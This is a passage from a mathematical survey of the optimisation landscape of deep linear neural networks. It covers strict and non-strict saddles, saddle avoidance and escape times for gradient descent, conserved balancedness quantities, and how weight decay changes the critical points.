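The two cases are the ends of a continuous family. If W₂ = diag(1, ε), the extra term is −εxy, and the smallest eigenvalue is −ε for ε between 0 and 1. The saddle is strict for every positive ε, but if ε is 10⁻⁸, the landscape is almost as flat as at ε = 0. A numerically computed rank also depends on the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. For a trained network, the size of the negative eigenvalue is therefore more informative than just whether the saddle is strict.

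### A formula for every global minimum

The analysis also gives an explicit formula for all global minima. Let U₊ contain the r leading eigenvectors of Σ as columns, and let U₋ contain the rest. Under the same assumptions on the data, Achour and colleagues prove that the weights are a global minimum exactly when they have the form

W_L = [U₊, U₋Z_L] D_{L−1}⁻¹,

W_h = D_h [I_r, 0; 0, Z_h] D_{h−1}⁻¹ for 1 < h < L,

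W₁ = D₁ [U₊ᵀW*; Z₁],

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks. The matrices D_h can be any invertible matrices, and the matrices Z_h can be any matrices of the right sizes.

Each D_h is a change of coordinates in one hidden layer, and it cancels in the product. In the new coordinates, r units in each hidden layer carry the useful signal. The Z matrices contain the weights of the remaining, spare units. Multiplying everything out gives

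W = U₊U₊ᵀW* + U₋Z_L⋯Z₁.

The second term always vanishes. If the narrowest layer is hidden, it has no spare units for this route to pass through. If the narrowest layer is the output, U₋ has no columns.

In the three-layer example with target diag(3, 1), every layer has exactly r = 2 units, so the formula reduces to W₃ = D₂⁻¹, W₂ = D₂D₁⁻¹ and W₁ = D₁ diag(3, 1). The global minima form an eight-dimensional set in the space of 12 weights. The determinants of D₁ and D₂ can each be positive or negative, so the set has four connected pieces, matching the count by Trager and colleagues in the first section.

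Saddles have a similar form, with k in place of r and the eigenvectors in J in place of the r leading ones. Every saddle can be written this way, but if k < r, weights of this form are not always saddles, because the spare units may carry a signal from input to output. Achour and colleagues prove that weights of this form are a critical point if at least two of the Z matrices are zero.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the target diag(3, 1), let W₂ = diag(1, 0) and W₁ = diag(0, 1), and let W₃ have a 1 in its upper right entry and zeros elsewhere. The end-to-end matrix is zero, so k = 0 and the Z matrices are the weight matrices up to a change of coordinates. None of them is zero, yet the gradient is zero. By the checklist, this point is a strict saddle because W₂ has rank 1 and XYᵀ has rank 2.

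### Descent paths that the Hessian misses

Joel Wendin and Claudio Altafini describe the same landscape in the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. They assume that no layer is narrower than the output and change coordinates so that the target is a diagonal matrix of singular values σᵢ. At a critical point, the end-to-end matrix is also diagonal, with some of the σᵢ kept and the others replaced by zeros. With d outputs, there are 2ᵈ such matrices. One fits the target as well as possible, and the rest belong to saddles.

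Wendin and Altafini find descent paths by following straight lines between these diagonal matrices instead of expanding the loss around a point. Suppose the second matrix keeps every singular value that the first keeps, plus some others. As the end-to-end matrix moves from the first to the second, each additional entry grows from 0 to σᵢ. At a fraction α of the way, that entry's contribution to the loss has fallen from ½σᵢ² to ½(1 − α)²σᵢ². The loss therefore decreases along the whole line, whatever the Hessian is at the starting point.

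In the non-strict example above, the line runs from diag(3, 0) to diag(3, 1). The weights can follow it because setting all three spare entries to the cube root of α makes the end-to-end matrix diag(3, α). As α rises from 0 to 1, the loss falls steadily from 0.5 to 0. This path does not show up in the Hessian because raising each spare entry from 0 to a small value s increases α by only s³.

A matrix that keeps k of the d singular values has 2ᵈ⁻ᵏ − 1 such lines leading down from it, one for each larger set of singular values that contains those k. The zero matrix has the most, even though the landscape is so flat at zero weights that Wendin and Altafini call this point "maximally non-strict". It is also the critical point with the highest loss, but it is not a local maximum.

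If neither matrix keeps everything that the other keeps, the loss does not necessarily decrease along the whole line between them. Between diag(0, 1) and diag(3, 0), for example, the loss is ½[9(1 − α)² + α²], which falls from 4.5 to 0.45 at α = 0.9 and then rises to 0.5. The point at α = 0.9 is not a local minimum of the training problem, because the loss still falls in other directions.

The survey also notes that a strict saddle can become non-strict when the weights are restricted. With the target diag(3, 1) again and all three weight matrices equal to diag(0, 1), the network keeps the weaker eigenvector, so the saddle is strict, and its smallest Hessian eigenvalue is −2. The corresponding direction changes off-diagonal weights. If all the matrices must remain diagonal, the missing component depends only on a product of three zero weights, so the loss decreases only at third order. Gradient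 flow that starts with diagonal matrices keeps them diagonal, so it never follows the off-diagonal direction. Such starting points have probability zero under ordinary random initialisation.

### An experiment on escape times

To compare the two kinds of saddle during training, Achour and colleagues used a five-layer network with ten inputs, four outputs and ten units per hidden layer. For each run, they generated 100 training examples, with inputs and targets drawn independently from Gaussian distributions. They then constructed a saddle at which the network kept the two leading eigenvectors of Σ.

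The strict and non-strict saddles had the same first and last matrices, the same end-to-end matrix and the same loss. They differed only in the three middle matrices, whose spare parts were identity matrices at the strict saddle and zero at the non-strict one. Each run started at a random point near one of these saddles. Each weight matrix was perturbed by about 10% of its norm, so the starting points were not extremely close to the saddles.

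The researchers trained the network with Adam at its default settings, 10,000 times from each kind of saddle. They recorded the escape epoch, the first pass through the data after which the loss was below the midpoint between its value at the starting saddle and its value at a critical point where the network also keeps the third eigenvector. Adam escaped quickly from the strict saddles. Near the non-strict saddles it usually needed many more epochs, and the loss stayed on a plateau that one could easily mistake for a global minimum.

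The experiment compares two rather extreme cases. At the non-strict saddle, all five matrices have rank two, and the end-to-end matrix can gain a third component only if all five do. A perturbation of size s can therefore lower the loss below the plateau by at most order s⁵, compared with s² at the strict saddle. At many other non-strict saddles the loss can fall by order s³, so they may be easier to leave. Adam would probably take longer to leave a strict saddle with very small spare weights in the middle matrices than it did with the identity matrices.

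The starting distances were also equal only in relative terms. The middle matrices have norm √10 at the strict saddle and √2 at the non-strict one, so their random perturbations were about 2.2 times larger at the strict saddle, which gave those runs a head start. The results support the claim that non-strict saddles can cause long plateaus, but they do not isolate the effect of strictness. They also do not show whether gradient descent eventually escapes, a question for the next section.

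## What a classification of critical points guarantees about gradient descent

For the smallest linear network, with loss ½(ab − 1)², we can follow gradient descent exactly. A step of size η multiplies the sum a + b by 1 + η(1 − ab) and the difference a − b by 1 − η(1 − ab). Near the saddle at the origin, ab is almost zero, so the sum grows by a factor of about 1 + η per step while the difference shrinks. With small steps, the weights can therefore reach the saddle only from the line a = −b, where the sum stays zero. A random starting point lies on that line with probability zero.

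### Why almost every start misses a strict saddle

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved the same for strict saddles in general. They considered a twice continuously differentiable loss whose gradient differs between any two points by at most K times their distance. If the step size is constant and below 1/K, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a given strict saddle. The proof has four steps:

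1. Near a critical point, a gradient step multiplies a small displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by about 1 − ηh, where h is the eigenvalue. This factor exceeds 1 if h is negative, so at a strict saddle at least one direction expands.
2. By the stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, all points whose later iterates stay near the saddle lie on a smooth surface. This surface has fewer dimensions than the whole space, so its volume is zero.
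3. A run that converges to the saddle eventually stays near it, so it must land on the surface after some number of steps.
4. If η is below 1/K, the gradient step has a smooth inverse. The starts that land on the surface after one step therefore also have zero volume, and so do those that land there after two steps, three steps and so on.

The original theorem applies only when there are at most countably many saddles, but the saddles of linear networks often form continuous families, such as the coordinate axes for ½(abc − 1)². *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) extended the result to such families. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers related algorithms, including mirror descent and block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time.

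Linear networks also violate the assumption about K. Their squared loss is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, where L is the depth, so no single K works everywhere. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2026) proved without this assumption that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size, however large.

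Musat and Boumal's main result concerns line search, which chooses a new step size at every iteration. The usual method tries a large step and keeps shrinking it by a fixed factor until the loss falls enough. A tiny change in the weights can change which step it accepts, so the update is discontinuous and the standard proof fails. Musat and Boumal changed one rule so that when the gradient is small, the search starts from the last accepted step size instead of the original large one. If the run converges, the step size eventually stops changing, and the argument for constant steps applies from then on. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) contains a similar theorem for step sizes fixed in advance.

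None of these results extends to all non-strict saddles. Musat and Boumal give the example x³, which has a non-strict saddle at zero. Gradient descent with a small step converges to zero from every point in an interval of positive numbers, so a random start can lead to the saddle with positive probability.

The theorems also do not show that gradient descent converges. They exclude strict saddles as limits, but the weights might grow forever or never settle. Lee and colleagues therefore add conditions that guarantee convergence to a single critical point: the weights stay bounded, the loss is analytic (a convergent power series describes it near every point), and the steps are small enough. The squared loss of a linear network is a polynomial in the weights and therefore analytic, so with small enough steps, it remains only to show that the weights stay bounded.

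### How long an escape takes

Suppose all L weights of a network with one unit per layer start at the same small value ε, and the target is 1. Under gradient flow they stay equal, and each weight w follows

dw/dt = wᴸ⁻¹(1 − wᴸ).

With two layers, w grows at a rate proportional to w, so it takes about ln(1/ε) to leave the neighbourhood of zero. With three layers, the rate is proportional to w², so the time is about 1/ε. The table gives the time until the product of the weights reaches ½.

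| Depth | Saddle at zero | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | strict | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | non-strict | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | non-strict | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes about 100 steps per unit of time, so starting from 0.001, it takes roughly 700 steps to escape the saddle at depth two and 100,000 at depth three. It escapes in every case, but the escape time depends far more on the starting point when the saddle is non-strict.

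A strict saddle can also slow gradient descent for a long time, but only if the weights come extremely close to the surface that leads into it. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, a sum of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 1 in only about 240 steps. A very long delay therefore requires a loss that sends many starting points into extremely thin bands around such surfaces. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs losses for which this happens with fairly natural random starts, and the escape time is exponential. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example with only two variables.

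Random noise prevents these delays. Noise of size 0.001 moves a + b away from zero, and the sum then grows by 10% per step, reaching 1 in about 70 steps. Ge and colleagues proved in 2015 that gradient descent with suitable noise finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time, and Jin and colleagues proved a similar result in 2017. Du and colleagues showed that such a method stays fast on their examples, where plain gradient descent takes exponential time.

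For deep linear networks, the guarantee from the noise theorems is weaker than it appears, because a point counts as an approximate local minimum if its gradient is small and its Hessian has no strongly negative eigenvalue. In a network with three weights, all equal to 0.001, the gradient has size about 0.000002 and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is about −0.002. An algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this point, although the loss there is almost as high as at the saddle, where all the weights are zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of training examples at each step, also has different noise from the noise in the theorems. Every training example has a zero gradient at the saddle, so there is no batch noise to move the weights away from it.

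### Exponential time in narrow, deep networks

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with one unit per layer and ordinary random starts. These networks have no bad local minima, but he proved that for targets such as −1, the number of steps gradient descent needs to converge grows exponentially with depth, except with exponentially small probability.

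Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, here draws each weight with mean zero and variance one. If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is below 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average absolute value below 0.000015. The gradient for each weight has the product of all the other weights as a factor, so it is tiny too. The harder part of Shamir's proof shows that the gradient stays tiny throughout a region around the start, so the weights cannot quickly reach a steeper part of the landscape.

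Training is still slow if all the weights start near 1 and the target is −1. The weights first shrink together, which reduces their positive product, and the gradient almost vanishes. Training speeds up only after one weight becomes negative, which makes the product negative and lets the other weights grow again. Shamir also proved an upper bound on the convergence time that is exponential in the depth, up to logarithmic factors, so gradient descent does eventually converge.

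Shamir then trained networks of 25×25 matrices on the target −I at depths two to eight, with 50 runs per setting and a limit of one billion steps. The results suggest that training time can also grow exponentially with depth in wider networks, at least for this target. He stresses that they do not rule out fast training for deep linear networks in general. This target is difficult because training that starts near the identity has to reverse the sign of every singular direction.

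### What stays constant during training

The layers of a linear network cannot change independently under gradient flow. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix. The gradients for neighbouring layers both contain G and the same remaining matrices, and the chain rule gives

W_{j+1}ᵀ ∇_{W_{j+1}}F = (∇_{W_j}F) W_jᵀ.

Under gradient flow, each weight matrix changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Adding this equation to its transpose therefore shows that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and W_jW_jᵀ change at the same rate. The difference

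W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

stays constant throughout training. Weights are balanced if all these differences are zero. Small random weights are approximately balanced, because the differences are quadratic in the weights.

In the two-weight network, the conserved quantity is a² − b², and it determines where every start ends up. The product changes at the rate

d(ab)/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − ab).

If a² − b² equals a nonzero number δ, then a² + b² is always at least |δ|, so the error 1 − ab shrinks at least as fast as e^(−|δ|t). This shows, without a theorem about saddles, that only starts with a² = b² can fail, and of these only the ones with a = −b do.

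In *Learning deep linear neural networks*, Bubacarr Bah, Holger Rauhut and colleagues use the conserved differences for networks of any depth. Assuming that XXᵀ is invertible, they first show that the weights stay bounded. The end-to-end matrix stays bounded because the loss never rises. That alone would still allow one layer to grow while another shrinks, as with the weights 1,000 and 0.001. The conserved differences prevent this because if one layer became very large, all the others would too, and so would their product. A theorem of Łojasiewicz then implies that, from any starting point, the weights converge to a single critical point.

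Bah and colleagues combined this result with saddle avoidance to find out which critical points training converges to. Non-strict saddles occur only where the end-to-end matrix has the lowest regression loss of any matrix of its rank, so almost every start leads to such a matrix. In two-layer networks, all saddles are strict, so almost every start leads to a global minimum.

For the target diag(3, 1) with two units in every layer, the theorem rules out diag(0, 1) as a limit for almost every starting point. With three or more layers, it still allows the optimum diag(3, 1), but also the zero matrix and diag(3, 0), which can be non-strict saddles. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) emphasises that the theorem does not prevent gradient flow from ending at the zero matrix.

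Bah and colleagues conjecture that training reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, at every depth. This strengthens the "overfitting conjecture" of Chitour, Liao and Couillet. Their 2018 paper, *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, proves that weaker conjecture for one hidden layer and almost all training data. When Bah and colleagues simulated networks with 2, 5, 10 and 20 layers, the end-to-end matrix approached the optimum from random starting points, but more slowly in larger networks.

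The qualifier "almost every" is necessary even with two layers. Bah and colleagues give an exact solution for an autoencoder with one hidden unit that starts with output weights equal to the negative of its input weights. Both sets of weights converge to zero. In a simulation from such a start, the weights approached zero and then moved away, probably because of rounding errors. This start is balanced, and the main theorem does not apply to balanced starts because together they have zero volume in the space of weights. A separate theorem shows that the flow from almost every balanced start of rank k reaches either the best matrix of rank k or a critical matrix of lower rank.

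### Wide networks and small starts

Two-layer networks also have guarantees on how fast training converges. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, extend the argument for a² − b² to wide networks. They treat each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights as one vector and take the covariance matrix of these vectors over all units. Certain eigenvalues associated with this matrix stay constant during training. If the gap between two of them is positive at the start, the loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast.

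For independent random weights with variance σ², the limiting rate in very wide networks is at least 4σ²κ, where κ measures how steep the loss is as a function of the end-to-end matrix and time is scaled to the width. Halving the typical size of the starting weights therefore cuts the guaranteed rate to a quarter. At finite width, the rate is almost the same with high probability if the number of hidden units is a large enough multiple of the number of inputs and outputs.

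Any guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum needs some condition on the starting weights. In Zhang and Peyré's counterexample, the hidden units receive only the first input and feed only the first output, while the target connects the second input to the second output. The incoming and outgoing weights cancel in the product, so the network computes zero. The gradient is also zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

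For deeper networks, Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent from Gaussian random weights converges exponentially fast to a global minimum if every hidden layer is wide enough. The required width grows only polynomially with depth, whereas in Shamir's result for width-one networks, the training time grows exponentially with depth. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* associates very wide networks with "lazy" learning, in which the weights start closer to a global minimum than to a saddle. The weights then move little, and the network trains almost like a linear model.

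Training behaves very differently when the initial weights are small. Take the target diag(3, 1) again, with identity inputs, and let every weight matrix start at 0.001 times the identity. The matrices stay diagonal, so each component grows separately. With two layers, the first component reaches half its target after a time of about 2.5 and the second after about 6.9. With three layers, the times are about 333 and 1,000. Between the two times, the end-to-end matrix is close to diag(3, 0) and the loss stays near 0.5. The rank grows by one at a time, and the training path passes close to a saddle at each plateau.

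With small random weights, the components do not separate as cleanly at first. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) uses a 2021 result of Jacot and colleagues on networks with three or more layers. According to this result, if the target has a single largest singular value, then in the limit of vanishing starting weights the end-to-end matrix is nearly rank one when it first leaves the neighbourhood of zero.

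Gusev and colleagues found that this stage can temporarily destroy a classifier's accuracy. Early in training, the outputs are tiny, but the correct class often already has the largest one. Then the leading component dominates. A rank-one network's outputs are all multiples of one vector, so it can predict at most two classes. Accuracy recovers only as further components grow. On the MNIST images, linear networks with two and three layers showed this fall and recovery, but a single matrix did not. For one artificial task, Gusev and colleagues proved that accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100% in the limit of small initializations and large problems. The loss never rises while this happens, so the fall in accuracy can't be seen in the loss curve or the list of critical values.

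### The blow-up method for non-strict saddles

At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian does not identify an expanding direction, so the proof of saddle avoidance fails at its first step. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, look for expansion in the higher-order terms instead. They write a displacement from the saddle as ru, where r is its length and u is a unit vector. If the first terms that do not vanish have degree k, the loss near the saddle is

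F = constant + rᵏp(u) + smaller terms,

where p is a function on the sphere of directions. Gradient flow slows down near the saddle by a factor of rᵏ⁻². Dividing out this factor changes the speed along each path but not the path itself, and gives, to leading order,

dr/ds = −k p(u) r and du/ds = −∇p(u),

where s is the rescaled time. These equations still make sense at r = 0. The single saddle point has become a whole sphere, on which the direction u follows the gradient flow of p.

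If p(u) is negative, r grows and the path moves away from the saddle. A path can therefore reach the saddle only by approaching critical directions of p at which p is zero or positive. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg call a saddle weakly strict if p has negative curvature at every such direction. These directions are then unstable, and the usual stable manifold argument applies to them. The current proof also requires the critical directions of p to be isolated, and a saddle with this property is called "tamed". By the theorem, the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to tamed, weakly strict saddles has zero volume.

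The three-layer loss ½(abc − 1)² satisfies both conditions at the origin. Its first non-constant term is −abc, so p(u) = −u₁u₂u₃. This function has 14 critical directions on the sphere:

- four where all coordinates have equal size and their product is positive, so p is negative and paths leave;
- four where all coordinates have equal size and their product is negative, so p is at its maximum;
- six along the coordinate axes, where p is zero and has a direction of negative curvature.

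The conserved differences a² − b² and b² − c² confirm the result. Both are zero at the origin, so a path can end there only if it starts with a² = b² = c², which gives four lines. On each line, paths that start where the product abc is positive lead to a global minimum, and those that start where it is negative lead to the origin. The only starting points that lead to the origin are therefore the origin itself and four rays, which match the four maxima of p.

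Wider networks rarely satisfy the tameness condition. If a hidden layer has two or more units, rotating them changes neither the product nor p, so critical directions usually form continuous families. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg conjecture that their theorems remain true without this condition. They prove that the origin of a linear network is weakly strict at every depth if XYᵀ is not zero. The same holds for any saddle where the number of zero weight matrices equals the degree k of the first terms that do not vanish. If the conjecture is true, gradient flow avoids all these saddles from almost every starting point.

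However, the conjecture would not cover every non-strict saddle of a linear network. When the end-to-end matrix is not zero, rescaling the first layer gives positive curvature, so the Hessian is not zero and k = 2. At a non-strict saddle, p is then never negative and has no negative curvature at its minimum, so the saddle is not weakly strict. One example is the three-layer saddle from the previous section, at diag(3, 0) with all three matrices of rank one. A proof of the conjecture could exclude the zero matrix as a limit in many cases, but proving convergence to a global minimum would also require an argument for saddles like this one.

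In October 2026, Gusev and colleagues still described convergence to a global minimum from small random starts as unproved for three or more layers.

### Stochastic gradient descent with a penalty

Practitioners usually train on random batches of examples, and bounding the weights is then much harder. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, proved a convergence theorem in October 2026 after adding the penalty

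λ(½‖w‖²)^β

to the squared loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. The exponent β must be at least the depth L, and if it equals L, the coefficient λ must also be large enough. Ordinary weight decay has β = 1, so the theorem excludes it for every network with a hidden layer.

The condition on β keeps the weights from diverging. The gradient of the squared loss on a batch can grow like the (2L − 1)-th power of the weights, so some batches can produce a very large step when the weights are large. The gradient of the penalty grows like the (2β − 1)-th power, and its contribution to the step always points towards zero. When β is larger than L, the penalty dominates once the weights are large enough. The step sizes must also stay within an upper limit and shrink at a rate that makes their sum infinite but the sum of their squares finite.

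Under these conditions, with probability one, the weights stay bounded, the penalised loss converges and its gradient tends to zero. The weights approach the set of critical points, though not necessarily a single point or a minimum. The origin remains a critical point because the penalty is flat there. If the network has three or more layers and XYᵀ is not zero, the origin is still a non-strict saddle, and the theorem does not rule it out as a limit.

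Nguegnang and colleagues leave open whether stochastic gradient descent stays bounded without a penalty, a question they call "very challenging". Their experiments suggest that the current conditions are stricter than necessary, since the weights in networks with three and four layers stayed bounded with β = 2 and with step sizes that shrink too slowly for the theorem. In their introduction, they write that earlier work "basically showed" that gradient flow converges to global minima from almost all starts, under suitable assumptions on the dimensions. For three or more layers, this claim is stronger than the theorem of Bah and colleagues, one of the two works they cite for it.

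### Whether landscape results matter for training

Some researchers object that a benign landscape is neither sufficient nor necessary for successful training. Training can be slow even without bad local minima, as in Shamir's networks, and even when the saddles are strict, as in the examples of Du and colleagues.

Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can converge exponentially fast to a global minimum even without a benign landscape. Their result covers deep networks without a bottleneck, which can have many non-strict saddles, and places two conditions on the initial weights. The weights must be approximately balanced, and the initial loss must be lower than the loss of every end-to-end matrix that lacks full rank. Since the loss keeps falling, training can never reach a matrix that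 lacks full rank, so it never reaches a saddle. With one unit per layer and a target of 1, the second condition requires the initial product of the weights to be between 0 and 2. Starting weights of 0.001 barely satisfy this condition, so the guaranteed convergence rate is low.

The objection holds for speed, which depends on the start, the depth and the width as well as on the critical points. But the proof by Arora and colleagues also uses the fact that every saddle in such a network has an end-to-end matrix of reduced rank. Shamir notes that standard random starts do not generally meet the conditions of that proof. The two-layer theorem of Bah and colleagues covers almost every start, however poor, and it depends directly on the proof that all saddles are strict. For deeper networks, the classification limits the final loss to at most r + 1 possible values, where r is the bottleneck width,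 and identifies the saddles that a proof of global convergence still has to exclude.

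## Adding weight decay: which minima and saddles appear

Weight decay adds a multiple of each layer's squared norm ‖W_l‖² to the loss, so the loss no longer depends only on the end-to-end matrix. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and about 100.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) analyses the smallest linear network, whose penalised loss is (ab − 1)² + μ(a² + b²). If μ is below 1, two minima at a = b = ±√(1 − μ) replace the curve of minima ab = 1, and the origin is still a strict saddle, with Hessian eigenvalues 2μ + 2 and 2μ − 2. If μ is 1 or more, the origin is the only critical point and the global minimum. The landscape is therefore benign for every μ > 0. With a third layer, zero weights become a local minimum however small the penalty is, so the landscape is no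 longer benign for every μ > 0.

### Why two layers stay benign

The nuclear norm ‖Z‖_* of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and it is a convex function. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as the rank of Z, then

‖Z‖_* = the minimum of ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) over all factors with W₂W₁ = Z.

If Z = USVᵀ, the balanced factors W₂ = U√S and W₁ = √S Vᵀ reach this value. No other pair with product Z does better, because ‖W₂W₁‖_* ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₂‖² + ‖W₁‖²).

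The training loss f(W₂W₁) + μ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) therefore has the same minimum value as f(Z) + 2μ‖Z‖_*, which is convex if f is convex. For f(Z) = ‖Z − Y‖², subtracting μ from every singular value of Y and replacing negative results with zero gives the minimising Z. If Y = diag(3, 1), the result is diag(2.5, 0.5) for μ = 0.5 and diag(1, 0) for μ = 2. Researchers use the same penalty to recover low-rank matrices from noisy measurements.

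Equal minimum values do not rule out bad local minima in the weights. For that we need the critical points. Let G be the gradient of f at W₂W₁. The gradient equations are

W₂ᵀG = −2μW₁ and GW₁ᵀ = −2μW₂.

Multiplying the first equation on the right by W₁ᵀ and the second on the left by W₂ᵀ gives two equations with the same left side, so W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. With the penalty, the layers are therefore balanced at every critical point. The equations also imply that G has singular value exactly 2μ along every singular direction the network uses. The end-to-end matrix solves the convex problem if no other singular value of G is larger than 2μ.

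Suppose one of them, g, is larger, with unit vectors u and v such that uᵀGv = −g. Suppose also the hidden layer has an idle direction, a unit vector a with W₂a = 0. By balance, aᵀW₁ = 0. Adding t·uaᵀ to W₂ and t·avᵀ to W₁ changes the end-to-end matrix by only t²uvᵀ. To second order, f falls by gt² and the penalty rises by 2μt², so the point is a strict saddle.

If no direction is idle and the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, the network uses every direction on that side. All singular values of G are then 2μ, and the point is a global minimum. So a two-layer network without a bottleneck keeps its benign landscape for any data and any twice-differentiable convex loss. With a bottleneck, whether the landscape is benign depends on the loss, as it did without a penalty. Chen and colleagues adapt earlier results to show that it is still benign for squared error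 with orthonormal inputs.

### Autoencoders that find the principal directions

Without a penalty, a linear autoencoder finds the principal components only up to an invertible matrix. Kunin and colleagues started from a paper by Plaut (2018), which reported that the components could be recovered from a trained autoencoder. They found that the paper's code used weight decay, which Plaut's theorem did not mention. Plaut retracted the theorem after they wrote to him.

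Their own analysis uses the loss ‖X − W₂W₁X‖² + μ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) and assumes that the singular values σᵢ of X are positive and distinct. At every critical point, the encoder W₁ is the transpose of the decoder W₂. To prove this, they consider C = (I − W₂W₁)XXᵀ. The gradient equations become μW₁ = W₂ᵀC and μW₂ = CW₁ᵀ, and they imply

C = (I − W₂W₁)XXᵀ(I − W₂W₁)ᵀ + μW₂W₂ᵀ.

So C is symmetric with no negative eigenvalue. Subtracting the transpose of the second gradient equation from the first gives (W₁ − W₂ᵀ)(C + μI) = 0. Since C + μI is invertible, W₁ = W₂ᵀ.

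The end-to-end matrix at a critical point is a sum of terms (1 − μ/σᵢ²)uᵢuᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is the i-th principal direction. Only directions with σᵢ² above μ can appear. Weight decay restricts the previously free matrix D to rotations and reflections, which do not affect the left singular vectors of the decoder. At the global minimum, these vectors are the leading principal directions. A penalty on ‖W₂W₁‖² would leave D unrestricted, so the decoder's left singular vectors would not have to match the principal directions.

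With weight decay μ, every critical point is still a global minimum or a strict saddle. However, the published formula overcounts the downhill directions when μ exceeds some eigenvalue σᵢ² of XXᵀ. For XXᵀ = diag(9, 1), one hidden unit and μ = 2, the formula gives two downhill directions at the origin, but only the direction with σᵢ² = 9 lowers the loss.

Kunin and colleagues also trained autoencoders with nine hidden units on 10,000 MNIST images, using either no penalty, a penalty on the product, or weight decay. The decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions, up to sign, only with weight decay.

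### Classifiers whose features are free variables

The two-layer result can be applied to nonlinear classifiers. Late in training, the last hidden layer of an image classifier often maps all training examples of a class to nearly the same feature vector. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths, and the angle between every pair is the same and as large as possible. This angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse.

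*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that replaces everything before the last layer with a separate feature vector for each training example, which the optimiser can change freely. The loss is cross-entropy on the outputs Wh + b, with weight decay on the classifier W, the features h and the bias b. The model is a two-layer linear network with a bias, and its input matrix is the identity.

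They proved that if all classes have equally many examples and the feature dimension d is larger than the number of classes K, every critical point is either a strict saddle or a global minimum with the geometry of neural collapse. Their descent direction uses a vector that W sends to zero, like the idle direction above. They conjectured the same result for d = K. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) studies that case. The two-layer argument above also shows that the landscape is benign for d = K, since the loss is jointly convex in the product and the bias. This argument does not need equal class sizes, which affect only the shape of the minima.

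The model leaves out much of a real network:

- The same earlier weights produce all the features, so a change that lowers the loss in the model may not be available to the network. Zhu, Ding and colleagues argue that very large networks can produce almost any features, but this does not show that small weight changes can produce every small change in them.
- Ordinary weight decay acts on the earlier weights and limits the features only indirectly.
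- Many networks apply an activation function that makes the features nonnegative, while the model allows any sign.
- The features exist only for training examples, as *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) points out, so the model makes no predictions about test data.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, all of which led to neural collapse. This supports the model's description of where training ends but does not show that the full network's landscape is benign.

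### Three or more layers

With three or more layers, only the penalty contributes to the Hessian at zero weights, so all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive. Zero weights are therefore a local minimum for any data, any smooth loss and any positive penalty. This minimum is bad whenever other weights achieve a lower loss.

Chen and colleagues credit two earlier findings of this kind. Mehta and colleagues used computational algebraic geometry to show that regularisation can create bad local minima in deep linear networks. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) derived formulas for the global minima and showed that the zero solution is a bad local minimum.

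Chen and colleagues then classified all critical points of

‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖².

They allow any target and layer widths, apart from the case with one unit in every layer, which needs only a direct calculation. The chain-rule identity behind the conserved differences in the previous section gives, at every critical point,

λ_{l+1}W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = λ_l W_lW_lᵀ.

The rescaled matrices √λ_l W_l therefore all have the same positive singular values, and their singular vectors line up from layer to layer. The singular vectors of the end-to-end matrix also match those of Y, so the problem separates into components. If Y has singular value y in some component, the shared singular value x in that component satisfies

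x^(2L−1) − √λ y x^(L−1) + λx = 0, where λ = λ₁λ₂⋯λ_L.

The corresponding singular value of the end-to-end matrix is s = xᴸ/√λ. Zero is always a root. For L ≥ 3 there can also be two positive roots, one double root or none.

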